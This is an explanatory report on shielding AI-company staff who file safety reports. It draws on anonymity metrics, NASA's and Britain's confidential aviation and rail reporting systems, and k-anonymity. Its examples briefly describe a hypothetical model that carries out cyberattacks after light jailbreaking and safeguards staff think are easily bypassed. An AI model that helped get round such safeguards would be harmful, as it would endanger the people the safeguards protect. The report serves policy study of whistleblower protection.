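# Generalizing, Delaying and Pooling Staff Safety Reports to Protect the People Who Make Them

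## How the content of a safety report can identify its author

In a safety report, someone tells another party about a danger they learned of at work. Airline and railway staff have made such reports for decades, and employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now make them too. Many of these employees leave their names off because they fear for their jobs, but the content of a report can still identify its author. If the author describes a test result that only forty people saw, the employer can rule out everyone else. If the author also repeats a remark from a small meeting, the employer may have only a handful of people left to consider.

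Re-identification is privacy researchers' term for working out who is behind a record after the name and other obvious identifiers have been removed. An organization that receives safety reports can make re-identification harder by changing what it passes on, and when. It can state the facts more generally, release reports late or in batches, wait until a second person reports the same thing, mix in reports from other companies, or act on a report without revealing that it exists. Each measure makes work harder for the people who need to check the report, fix the problem or learn from it.

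### What AI staff report, and to whom

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around its safeguards), will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think people could easily bypass, and it misrepresents the test results in public. An employee who knows the results takes them to a government agency.

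Real concerns follow similar patterns. In *Case Studies*, a collection from AIWI, an organization that advises insiders at AI companies, the named whistleblowers' concerns are about either unsafe products or the suppression of knowledge about risks. The recipients vary more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions company boards and designated government bodies, and many insiders go to journalists.

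Bullock and Arnold point out that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. This knowledge makes these employees worth hearing, but it also makes them easy to find, because there tend to be few of them. They have reason to fear retaliation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases. Protect, a British charity that runs a legal advice line, puts the figure at 71% of its callers in its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Both samples probably overstate the risk for an ordinary reporter, since one consists of famous cases and the other of people who needed legal advice.

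### Counting the suspects

The observer is anyone trying to work out who made a report, usually the employer, who knows which staff had access to what. The anonymity set is everyone who could have made the report, given everything the observer knows.

A hypothetical developer has 2,000 staff. Forty of them saw the result of an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Six of those forty attended the meeting where managers discussed the result and decided to release the model anyway. One of the six writes a report.

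| What the author includes | People who could have written it | Bits this fact gives away | Bits left | Each person's chance of being the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the company is about to release an unsafe model | 2,000 | – | 11.0 | 0.05% |
| The evaluation result | 40 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.5% |
| A remark from the meeting | 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 16.7% |

A bit here is one halving of the list of suspects. By including the result, the author shortens the list fiftyfold, and log₂ 50 is 5.6. Going from 40 people to 6 costs another 2.7. (The table's figures are rounded.)

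If a report includes a remark that only six people heard in a meeting, there are six suspects, whether the company has 2,000 employees or 20,000. Including several facts can narrow the list further, because the author must have known all of them. Suppose 40 people saw an evaluation result and another group of 40, overlapping with the first, saw the release schedule. A report with either fact alone leaves 40 suspects, but if only five people saw both, a report with both facts leaves five.

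Employers can automate this sifting. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a summary of 16 anonymous disclosures, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and fed it news articles to find out which staff had access to the leaked information.

So far the arithmetic assumes that the observer suspects everyone in the set equally. In 2002 two groups independently proposed a way to drop that assumption: Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, and Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*. Both were studying systems that hide the sender of an electronic message by shuffling it among other people's messages. Both used entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the observer gives person *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being the author,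 then

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

H is the observer's remaining uncertainty, in bits. It is highest when everyone is equally likely, and zero when the observer is certain.

Serjantov and Danezis called H itself the "effective size" of the set. In 2008, Andersson and Lundin objected in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics* that a number of bits does not correspond to a number of people, and proposed 2 to the power H instead. From here on, "effective size" means this second quantity, which is the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer exactly as uncertain. In one of their examples, an observer has five suspects, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. H is 1.875 bits, so the effective size is about 3.7. With six equally likely suspects, the effective size is six.

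They also showed that H is a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs to single out the author. For the six people at the meeting, that limit is 2.6. An employer who can answer well-chosen questions, such as whether the author was on leave that Friday or had the slides, will identify the author in fewer than three questions on average.

Díaz and colleagues instead divided H by the highest value it could take for a set of that size. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is useful for comparing systems with different numbers of users. It is not much use to a person deciding whether to report, because the score is a perfect 1 whether there are two equally likely suspects or 2,000.

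Díaz and colleagues distinguished hiding who sent a message from removing the identifying information in the message, and modelled only the first. The formula still applies to safety reports because it needs only the observer's probabilities, but those are hard to get. In a message-shuffling system, an analyst can calculate them from the traffic. For a safety report, they depend on what a few managers and security staff believe, which neither the author nor the organization receiving the report can see. Any effective size for a real report is therefore an estimate, and probably too high, because the employer may know things that rule out other suspects.

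### Suspicion that comes before the report

People who take a concern outside the company have often raised it inside first, and the employer remembers who they were.

Half is a reasonable working figure for the share of external whistleblowers who reported internally first. In Beri and Baker's sample, 15 of 30 whistleblowers made their first report internally and at least 83% made their last one to an outside party, which implies that between 40% and 60% of those who ended up outside had started inside. Four of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection went from internal to external channels. The trade publication Civil Society reports, in *Whistleblowing line sees 37% increase in calls from charitable sector*, that most of the non-profit staff who called Protect, 375 people, had already raised the matter with their charity. None of these is a random sample of people who report.

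Suppose that only one of the forty people who saw the evaluation result, an engineer, had objected to the release in writing. Even if the author leaves the meeting out of the report, an observer who believes that half of all outside reporters complained internally first will give the engineer a 50% chance of being the author and each of her 39 colleagues about 1.3%. The effective size of the group drops from 40 to about 12.5.

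Suppose the author leaves out the evaluation result too, so that any of the 2,000 staff could have written the report. The effective size rises to 89, but the probability that the engineer wrote it stays at 50%. She is the only person who fits the description "complained first", and adding people who do not fit it does not lower her probability. Adding people who do fit would lower it. If three colleagues, including her, had objected, the probability would be one in six for each.

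So the effective size can be fairly large even when one person is very exposed. In *Measuring Anonymity Revisited* (2004), Tóth, Hornák and Vajda gave the example of one suspect at 50% and a hundred others at 0.5% each. The entropy is the same as for 20 equally likely suspects, yet the observer's best guess is right half the time instead of one time in 20. The three researchers preferred to report the highest probability that the observer can assign to anyone. If nobody is above 5%, the effective size is at least 20, but an effective size of 20 still allows one suspect to be far above 5%, so it makes sense to report both numbers.

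The engineer may not have written the report. A manager who acts on the best guess will punish an innocent person half the time.

Raising a concern internally gives the employer a dated record of who was worried about what, which can help it identify the author of a later report. Yet a lot of sensible advice encourages people to do this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests taking significant concerns first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers for information about securities fraud, does not require them to report internally, but its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that doing so can raise the award. Both arrangements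 encourage people to give the company a chance to fix the problem, and often it will.

### Confidential reports, anonymous reports and their three audiences

The recipient of a confidential report knows who the reporter is and keeps it from others, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know. If the employer reads the same text in both cases, any identifying details will lead to the same suspects. The two kinds of report differ in what can go wrong and in what the recipient can do.

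Confidentiality protects a reporter only if the people who receive the report maintain it. Protect describes a luxury-shop worker, whom it calls Georgia, who saw her manager overcharge a customer and keep the difference. She reported this through her employer's whistleblowing channel and asked for confidentiality. The company called her to a meeting with HR and the manager, had her repeat her whole account, and dismissed her the next day. Internal channels at AI companies may also promise little protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

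Anonymity removes that danger but makes it harder for the recipient to ask questions. A two-way channel helps. Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) credits such tools with bringing out more information over time, even when the first contact is anonymous. Safecall sells hotlines, so it has an interest in saying this, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The recipient can also ask how many people knew each fact, and leave out those that could identify the reporter. An anonymous reporter with no return channel has to make that judgment alone, before sending anything.

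What counts as dangerous depends on who will read the text, and there are three audiences.

The intake body receives reports and decides what to pass on, to whom and when. It might be a regulator, a charity, an office inside the company or, in most recent AI cases, a newspaper. It needs the most detail. If the report is confidential, the intake body already knows who the author is, so for it the effective size of the group of possible authors is one.

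The employer is often the only party able to fix the problem a report describes. It is also the party best able to work out who wrote the report, because it has the access logs and calendar invitations, and people there remember who objected.

To members of the public, including other developers, researchers and legislators, a remark from a six-person meeting could have come from anyone at the company. But the employer also sees what is published, so anything made public has to protect the report's author from the employer too. A figure for effective size is therefore meaningful only for a specified observer. *Anonymity Metrics Revisited* (Díaz, 2005) likewise stresses that the results of anonymity measures are no longer valid once the attacker changes.

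### Three tests of usefulness

A report with no content would fully protect its author but be useless. Any measure that widens the anonymity set, the group of people who could have written the report, should therefore also be judged by how useful the report remains. Three tests cover most of that judgment.

The recipient of a safety report needs to be able to check whether it is true without taking the author's word for it. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people, so an intake body needs a way to tell good reports from bad ones. One whistleblower whom the agency singled out had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas and targeted requests. This kind of detail also helps identify whoever supplied it.

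**Can the recipient fix it?** Someone with the power to act must be able to tell from the report which model, safeguard or decision needs to change. A report can meet the first criterion but not this one, for instance if it proves to a regulator that a developer skipped some tests but doesn't show which ones.

One test of a report is whether the recipient can compare it with others and see that the same problem keeps happening. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises the possibility that systems from different developers share the same vulnerability, which no single company's staff could notice. This test requires the least from each report, but the reports must describe similar problems in similar terms.

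In the invented example, the bare statement that the company is about to release an unsafe model fails the first two tests. The company's board could do little with it except ask the managers whether it is true. If the report also gives the evaluation result, the board can demand the test records and engineers can work on the safeguard. Including the result reveals 5.6 bits of information about the author's identity, but it achieves most of the report's purpose. The remark from the meeting reveals another 2.7 bits and adds evidence that managers knew. Whether that evidence is worth including depends on the complaint. If the concern is that managers lied about the result, the case may depend entirely on what was said at the meeting.

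### How much detail recent disclosures contained

AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026 about AI safety and the conduct of AI companies. Most were made through the press, and the number of insiders behind each ranged from one to more than 30. AIWI worked from published reporting and did not contact the companies.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. They said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into what used to be a six-month window, and that OpenAI had run tests on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. These details were specific enough for others to check, and AIWI records that METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account. They were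 also specific enough for OpenAI to narrow any search for the sources to people close to the testing. Describing one of the eight as a tester of OpenAI's o3 model narrowed the possibilities further. Journalists add such descriptions to show that a source is credible, but, like the reported facts, they reveal bits of information about who the source is.

In August 2025, an anonymous Meta employee was behind a Reuters story based on a 200-page internal policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" talk. The disclosure was easy to verify because Meta confirmed that the document existed. The problem was also easy to fix, at least on paper, because Meta could revise the text, and it did. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. A document of this kind may expose its source less than one would think. Legal staff, engineers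 and the chief ethicist had all approved it, so presumably far more people had read it than attend a typical meeting. The main danger to the source is that the employer may keep a log of who opened or downloaded the file.

Some claims can be checked with almost no information from the person who makes them. In one news story, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. The story also reported that xAI had filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. The center can check that claim against its own files, whoever made it.

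In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) made a much vaguer disclosure. It drew on more than two dozen sources for the claim that the gap between AI's power and human control of it is widening dangerously fast. Almost anyone at either company could hold that view, so the claim by itself does little to help an employer identify a source. It also doesn't identify a test record that a regulator could request or a safeguard that an engineer could repair. Its value lies in the third test, because people at two rival companies have the same fear about models that the public has not seen.

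## How aviation and rail reporting systems remove identities

NASA, the US space agency, has removed identities from aviation safety reports since April 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who wants to report one, and publishes a selection without names. NASA also runs a smaller system for US railroads, and Britain has its own systems for aviation and rail. The people who run these systems all ask reporters to identify themselves, so the reports are confidential rather than anonymous. They have also had to decide how much detail to remove so that readers cannot tell who wrote a report.

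### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

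The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports for six months. This history comes from *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who ran the Aviation Safety Reporting System until 2018. Pilots had reason to stay silent, since the FAA can fine them and suspend their certificates. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that another organisation had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA, which studied human error and had no power to punish anyone. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and let NASA run it. Under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for reports and NASA will not hand them over, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. NASA also bars its analysts from working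 for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The change of recipient may not be the only reason the second attempt worked. Connell recalls that the FAA's deputy administrator also fought for much stronger immunity for people who reported. Both changes came at about the same time, so it's hard to know which one persuaded pilots.

### One report from arrival to destruction

Imagine a first officer who mishears a clearance and takes her airliner below its assigned altitude. She fills in a form. The top part, the identification strip, has her name and contact details, and the rest is her account of what happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the form then goes through these steps:

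1. NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs full analysis. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the captain or the controller also wrote in about the descent, the analysts combine the reports into one record.
4. An analyst codes the report under standard headings and may telephone the first officer about anything unclear. Her answers go into the record.
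5. NASA returns the identification strip to her and keeps no copy.
6. NASA deletes or broadens whatever else could identify her, her colleagues or her airline. After a final check the record enters the public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA's analysts have to call the pilot before they return the identifying strip, because the strip is their link to her. While they have it, they can ask her why she misheard the clearance, which is probably what other pilots most need to know. After they return it, nobody at NASA can look up who she was, whether out of carelessness, malice or pressure from above. Nobody can ask her another question either, so if ten similar reports arrive next spring, the analysts will have to rely on what they wrote down.

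Combining the reports also has to happen early. Without a flight number and a date, two accounts of one descent look like two descents.

The strip also serves as the first officer's receipt. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine or suspend her if she broke it inadvertently, committed no crime, had no accident, has a clean record for the previous five years and can prove that she sent her report within ten days. Because she holds the proof, NASA does not need a list of everyone who has reported.

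Most reports never go through all six steps. NASA keeps basic categories for every report, but in 2018 only about 7% reached the public database. NASA may also de-identify reports more slowly than it used to. The FAA's earlier *Advisory Circular 00-46D* promised de-identification normally within 72 hours if the analysts had no questions, while the 2021 version promises it only in a "timely manner". The growing number of reports may be the reason, since NASA received about 400 a month in the program's early days and now usually receives more than 10,000.

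### What the analysts delete and what they broaden

| Detail | What NASA does with it |
|---|---|
| Reporter's name and contact details | Deletes them with the identification strip |
| Colleagues, airline or railroad | Deletes the name or substitutes a neutral label |
| Place | Usually substitutes a label, such as "ZZZ" for an airport or "Station X" on a railroad |
| Date and time | Deletes them or broadens them, for instance to the month |
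| Type of aircraft | Has kept make and model since 1995, but describes most light aircraft only as "high-wing" or "low-wing" |
| Train number, milepost and speeds | Substitutes letters |
| What happened and why | Keeps it |

The treatment of aircraft has changed the most. According to the FAA's notes on the database, NASA removed make and model until 1995, so nobody outside NASA could use the database to spot a fault in one type of aircraft. The exception for light aircraft described in General Aviation News (2019) makes sense if the worry is how many people could have written a report. Thousands of people fly a common airliner, but an unusual light aircraft at a small airfield may have only one owner.

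NASA also keeps more detail than it publishes. The fields it retained internally for every report included location, make and model, and the month and year (NASA, 2017). Its staff should therefore be able to count events at one airport even though the public record calls it ZZZ.

Removing a fixed list of fields is not enough, because a detail that is harmless in one report can identify the author of another. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by Connell's successor, describes de-identification as a case-by-case process that takes operational expertise. Only someone who knows the job can tell which details are rare and which ones the lesson depends on.

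NASA's *Confidentiality* gives an example of an edited report from the agency's railroad system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). In the original, Train 123 is running from "NASA Ames" to "Kennedy Space Center" at 50 miles an hour. It enters a "Form A restriction" at milepost 100 at 32 miles an hour, 2 over the limit. The driver had heard about the restriction in the job briefing but misjudged the braking distance. In the edited version, Train A runs from Station X to Station Y. "Form A" becomes "Temporary Speed Restriction", presumably because not every railroad uses the first term. Letters replace the milepost and all the speeds, but the analyst has added a note in brackets that the train was going 2 miles an hour too fast.

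The note matters because a safety reader needs to know how far over the limit the train was, but hardly needs to know the limit itself. The analyst calculated the difference, removed the numbers that could identify the train, and kept the driver's explanation almost word for word.

The edited report then goes to a Peer Review Team for the reporter's own railroad, and the team can recommend changes to the company. Its members know which railroad the report concerns even with the company name removed. If one of them also had access to the railroad's speed recordings, they could look for trains that entered a restriction 2 miles an hour too fast. The fewer such trains there were, the easier it would be to identify the driver. The numbers may be small. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on its reporting systems, gives an upper estimate of 4,000 C3RS reports a year, and GAO, the audit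 office of the US Congress, has listed 23 participating railroads, which would average about 170 reports a year each.

### Urgent hazards, accidents and crimes

Some hazards, such as a broken runway light, are too urgent to wait for a newsletter. If NASA finds one when it first reads a report, it immediately removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem, though it can't order a repair. By April 2026, it had issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

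Alerts can name places that would be left out of the public database. One in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. Another led the FAA to correct a chart on which a holding pattern differed from the controllers' version. The first alert had to name Los Angeles because the markings could not be fixed if the location was given only as ZZZ. Naming it was also fairly safe for the reporter, because every crew that used the taxiway could have seen the markings.

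An alert can also lead someone to check a reporter's claim. One pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft fitted with after-market winglets had oscillated in light turbulence. Without needing to know who the pilot was, the FAA looked for similar incidents, found about forty, and began a formal review of the risk. Outside the alert process, nobody investigates whether ASRS reports are true, and the FAA advises against using them to measure trends. The reports are more useful for explaining why people make mistakes.

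Reports of accidents and crimes are not kept confidential. NASA passes accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department. It leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report and asks people not to send them to ASRS.

### How many reports, and how many leaks

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and the 2025 filing gives an upper estimate of 126,000 a year. The number of reports varies with the season and the amount of flying. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

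About 85% of the expected 126,000 reports come from airlines, which forward reports their staff have made on company forms. The airline therefore already has a version of the original. NASA's editing can protect the pilot from the FAA and from strangers who read the database, but it can't hide the report from the airline.

The FAA states that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of ASRS, and AOPA cites the same claim. Both NASA and the FAA have an interest in saying so, but it is probably true, since a publicized leak would have frightened pilots away and they have instead filed more and more reports. The claim covers only disclosures by NASA, and doesn't rule out that a chief pilot has read a published report and recognized the flight.

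NASA puts the contract for processing reports, which includes removing identities by hand, at about $3 million a year for each of its two systems. At the estimated volumes, that is about $24 per aviation report and $750 per railroad report, although most aviation reports get only a quick reading.

### Whether reporters approve the text

NASA's analysts decide what to delete without asking the reporter to approve the result. CHIRP, a British charity that has collected aviation reports since 1982, gives reporters more control. CHIRP's *What we do* says its staff discuss a report with the person who sent it and need that person's consent before they approach an outside body, and again before they publish. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* says the charity does not normally take anonymous reports because it cannot validate them. According to CHIRP, only the staff member handling a report knows who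 sent it, and even the charity's expert advisers see an edited version.

CHIRP's published procedure includes no step where reporters approve the final text, even if they have consented to pass on the concern. Such a step would be useful because a reporter can spot identifying details that an analyst might miss. For example, an analyst may know that night shifts are small without knowing that only three people were on the platform that night.

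CHIRP takes up the matter with the other organization and tells the reporter the outcome, so it has to keep the reporter's personal details until then. It deletes them when it closes the case, but they could leak before that. ASRS can destroy the link between report and reporter sooner because it doesn't try to get each reporter an answer.

CIRAS, which was modelled on CHIRP, covers British railways and some other transport. It began in Scotland in 1996 and went national after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. An analyst interviews the reporter, writes up the concern and sends it to the company, which must reply. CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016), a guide for the staff who receive these reports at each company, lists eight stages, which include getting the reporter's permission for an interview but not their approval of the written report.

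Because CIRAS writes to the company the reporter is worried about, it has stricter rules than ASRS about what to leave out. In *Protecting your identity*, CIRAS promises never to include job titles, and to mention a location only if enough staff work there. It can still name many places under this rule. Its *Reports closed* (2026) lists a slipping hazard at Long Buckby station and damp and mould at West Finchley. Passing train crews could presumably have noticed the slipping hazard, but the damp and mould sounds more like a complaint from the station's own staff.

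Deleting details does little to reduce suspicion that existed before the report. According to internal CIRAS figures in *Mitigating Safety Risk Through Confidential Reporting* (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017), the reporter had already raised the concern with the employer in 76% of cases. Using that figure instead of the 50% in the example of the engineer who objected in writing, the chance that she wrote the report would rise to 76%, however vague the report. CIRAS asks people how they first worded the concern, then words it differently. This stops a manager from matching phrases, but anyone who remembers who complained about the icy platform can still make a good guess.

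According to the handbook, CIRAS sometimes has to remove locations, times and specific incidents, and it accepts that companies can then find a report difficult to investigate. Even so, Langer and two colleagues say that more than 70% of reports prompt some positive action. All three worked for CIRAS, so the figure may be too high. Vague reports are most useful when several describe the same problem. The FRA's *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the UK Rail Industry*, a 2003 account by the CIRAS steering committee, describes complaints from train drivers across the country that the headlights on some new trains dazzled them. The industry checked the alignment of the lights and revised its standard without needing to know which driver had met which train.

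If the analyst concludes that no wording would protect the reporter, CIRAS drops the report and suggests other ways to raise the concern. According to the handbook, CIRAS "often" receives reports that it cannot process for this reason. CIRAS says it has kept every reporter's identity confidential since 1996, and refusing the reports most likely to identify someone must have helped.

### The pilot survey that lost its details

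NASA has also had to defend removing too much information. Between 2001 and 2004, its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots by telephone. NASA wanted to measure how often events such as bird strikes and near misses happened, which ASRS can't do because people choose what to report. NASA closed the survey in early 2005 without publishing the answers.

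The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* (2005, updated in 2008) is a highly critical account of what followed. The Associated Press asked for the data and NASA refused, saying that release could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" airlines. At a congressional hearing in October 2007, Michael Griffin, NASA's head, called that wording regrettable. He said NASA had refused mainly to protect the people who had answered, because the raw data included confidential commercial information and details that could compromise pilots' anonymity. NASA released an edited version that December.

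The editors had removed the day and month of each interview, the size of the airline's fleet, and whether the pilot was recalling the past 30 or 90 days. They had also replaced the make and model of aircraft with four size categories, so an Airbus 300 and a Boeing 777 both became "widebody". Jon Krosnick, the Stanford professor who was lead consultant on the survey's methods, said these changes made proper analysis impossible. If a pilot and co-pilot both mentioned the same bird strike, researchers could no longer tell that it was one event.

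Some of NASA's deletions are easy to defend. The size of a fleet can identify an airline almost as well as its name, and with the aircraft type and a date, the airline might recognize an incident and look up the crew. Deleting the recall period is harder to defend. It seems unlikely to expose anyone once the interview date is gone, and nobody can work out a rate without it, since three bird strikes in 30 days are three times as frequent as three in 90.

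Krosnick had a stake in the project, but his objection about double counting seems right, and NASA could have addressed it. ASRS analysts combine reports of the same event before they delete the details. NASA could have tried to do the same with the survey, or published its own corrected rates alongside the edited data. Its first refusal also did lasting damage to its case, because mentioning the commercial welfare of airlines gave outsiders reason to suspect that the deletions protected companies as well as pilots.

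### What does not carry over to AI developers

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can hide who filed a report partly because many flight crews make similar mistakes. Suppose a first officer reports a mistake during descent, and the full report would narrow the possible authors to her and the captain. NASA deletes the flight, airport and day but keeps the month and aircraft type. If 50 two-pilot crews made the same kind of mistake in that type of aircraft that month, there are now 100 possible authors, which adds about 5.6 bits of uncertainty.

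At the invented AI developer, 40 people saw the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the company ran only one such evaluation that quarter, an editor who replaces the date with the quarter still leaves the same 40 possible reporters. AIWI counted only 16 anonymous disclosures in a year across the AI industry, so there are also too few similar reports to hide one among them. Other industries have tried to build a large enough set by pooling reports from many airlines or hospitals.

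Misreading a chart is also a different kind of event from deciding to release a dangerous model. NASA (2021) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, and CIRAS says the same of itself. Both are mostly meant to find out how an honest mistake or a hazard arose. An employee of an AI company may allege that managers deliberately misled the public or a regulator. If that were a crime, NASA's rules would require it to forward the report with the employee's name attached.

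Even if a pilot's name got out, immunity would still give the pilot some protection from the FAA, at least for an inadvertent mistake. On railroads with a written agreement, people who report to C3RS can also get waivers from company discipline, according to NASA. These protections give anyone who might try to identify a reporter less to gain, and they mean that reporters don't depend on de-identification alone. An AI developer's employee who reports the company's conduct usually has no such agreement with the company, and isn't asking to be forgiven for their own mistake.

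So NASA's clean record is weaker evidence that removing identities would protect reporters in AI than it looks. The FAA has promised not to use the reports against pilots, and the airlines already hold versions of most of them, so few readers have both wanted to identify a reporter and needed the edited text to do it. CIRAS is the closer precedent, because the employer reads the report and often remembers who complained. When a report is hardest to anonymize, CIRAS sends the employer nothing. For an AI developer, the withheld reports could include the most valuable ones, since often only the few people who built a model know what is wrong with it.

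## Rewriting an AI safety report in more general terms

CIRAS sends the employer nothing when it can find no safe wording for a report. Before withholding a report, an editor can try generalization, which means replacing a specific fact with a broader one that is still true, such as "8 October" with "the last quarter of the year". This protects the author only if more people could have written the broader version, and it usually gives the reader less detail, so the editor has to decide how much to generalize each fact.

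### Generalization ladders

The best-known method for deciding this comes from work on medical records. A Massachusetts agency had released data on about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, believing the data were anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and matching it to the medical data by birth date, sex and postal code. Six Cambridge voters shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code, so she could tell which records were his. She estimated that the same three facts would probably single out 87% of Americans.

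Her remedy, k-anonymity, applies to the whole table. Every combination of values that an outsider could look up elsewhere must appear in at least *k* of the released records, if it appears at all. If *k* is 5, a search for Weld's combination will find either nobody or at least five people.

To meet the rule, the data holder moves values up a generalization ladder. In the companion paper *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression*, Sweeney gives a ladder for postal codes: 02138 becomes 0213\*, then 021\*\*, then \*\*\*\*\*. Each step covers a larger area, and the last reveals nothing. The data holder should stop as soon as the table reaches *k*, because generalizing further loses detail unnecessarily.

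There are often several ways to generalize a table so that every row matches at least one other. In Sweeney's example, a table lists eight people by race and postal code, each with a different combination. Moving either the codes or race up one rung gives everyone a match, with race changing from "Black" or "White" to "Person". To choose, she works out how far each value has moved as a fraction of its ladder's height, then subtracts the average from 1. If the codes move one rung out of three and race does not move, the average is 1/6 and the precision is 0.83. If race moves one rung out of two instead, the precision is 0.75. She would therefore generalize the codes.

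This score depends on how many levels of generality someone happened to define. Sweeney suggests giving more weight to the values that matter most. For a safety report, that advice is more useful than the score, since a recipient may badly need one fact and have no use for another.

Generalized data also remain true, whereas adding random noise makes individual records false. Sweeney mentions fraud detection as a use that needs true records. A safety report needs to be true too, because one false detail gives the employer an honest reason to deny the whole report.

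### Why a report is harder to edit than a table

Sweeney assumes that the data holder can pick out which labeled fields in a table also appear elsewhere, and she accepts that people become easier to identify if the data holder gets this wrong. A written report has no labeled fields, and almost any phrase in it can help narrow down who wrote it, such as "our team" or the word "again" in "I ran the test again".

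k-anonymity counts matching records within a release, so a release of one report can never score above 1. An editor can instead count the people in the outside world who fit the report, which Sweeney calls a k-map. For a safety report, that count is the size of the anonymity set. Sweeney preferred to count records because a data holder can do that from the table alone, while counting people requires knowing what outsiders know. For a safety report, the editor would need to know what is in the employer's records, which the report's author can usually judge better than the intake body.

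Researchers have therefore looked for other approaches to single documents. *C-sanitized* (2014) proposed one that tries to automate the judgment of human redactors. In *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023) split the task into two steps, which an editor can also do by hand. The first is to find the passages that might identify someone, and the second is to rate the risk of each, alone and in combination.

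### Six steps, and a worked example

1. List every fact in the draft, including those it only implies.
2. Estimate how many people knew each fact.
3. Estimate how many people knew each combination of facts.
4. Keep, broaden or drop each fact, depending on how much it reveals and what the recipient needs it for.
5. Count again, using the new text.
6. Ask the reporter to read and approve the result.

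Suppose that someone at the invented developer with 2,000 staff writes this:

> Our team ran the cyberattack evaluation on Heron, the new model. After light jailbreaking, it completed 7 of 10 simulated attacks, but the company's limit is 3. The head of product told the launch meeting that our rivals wouldn't wait for us, and approved the release.

Nine testers saw the score. Forty people, including the testers and the managers who approve launches, received a summary saying that Heron had exceeded the limit. Six of the forty attended the launch meeting, and two of those six were testers.

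| Fact in the draft | People who knew it | What the recipient needs it for | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is Heron | 2,000 | Finding the right records and safeguards | Keep |
| Heron exceeded the limit for cyberattacks | 40 | Understanding the danger | Keep |
| It completed 7 of 10 attacks | 9 | Judging how bad the result was | Broaden to "exceeded the limit" |
| "Our team" ran the evaluation | 9 | Nothing | Drop |
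| What the head of product said | 6 | Showing that managers knew | Replace with "managers had the result before the launch" |

Only the two testers at the launch meeting knew everything in the draft. Where possible, the reporter should count such people by going through the actual names. An editor who calculated the number instead could get it badly wrong, because someone who has access to one sensitive fact is likely to have access to others. Of 2,000 people, nine saw the score and six heard the remark. If the two facts were treated as unrelated, the expected number of people who knew both would be 0.03, which would suggest that nobody could have written the report.

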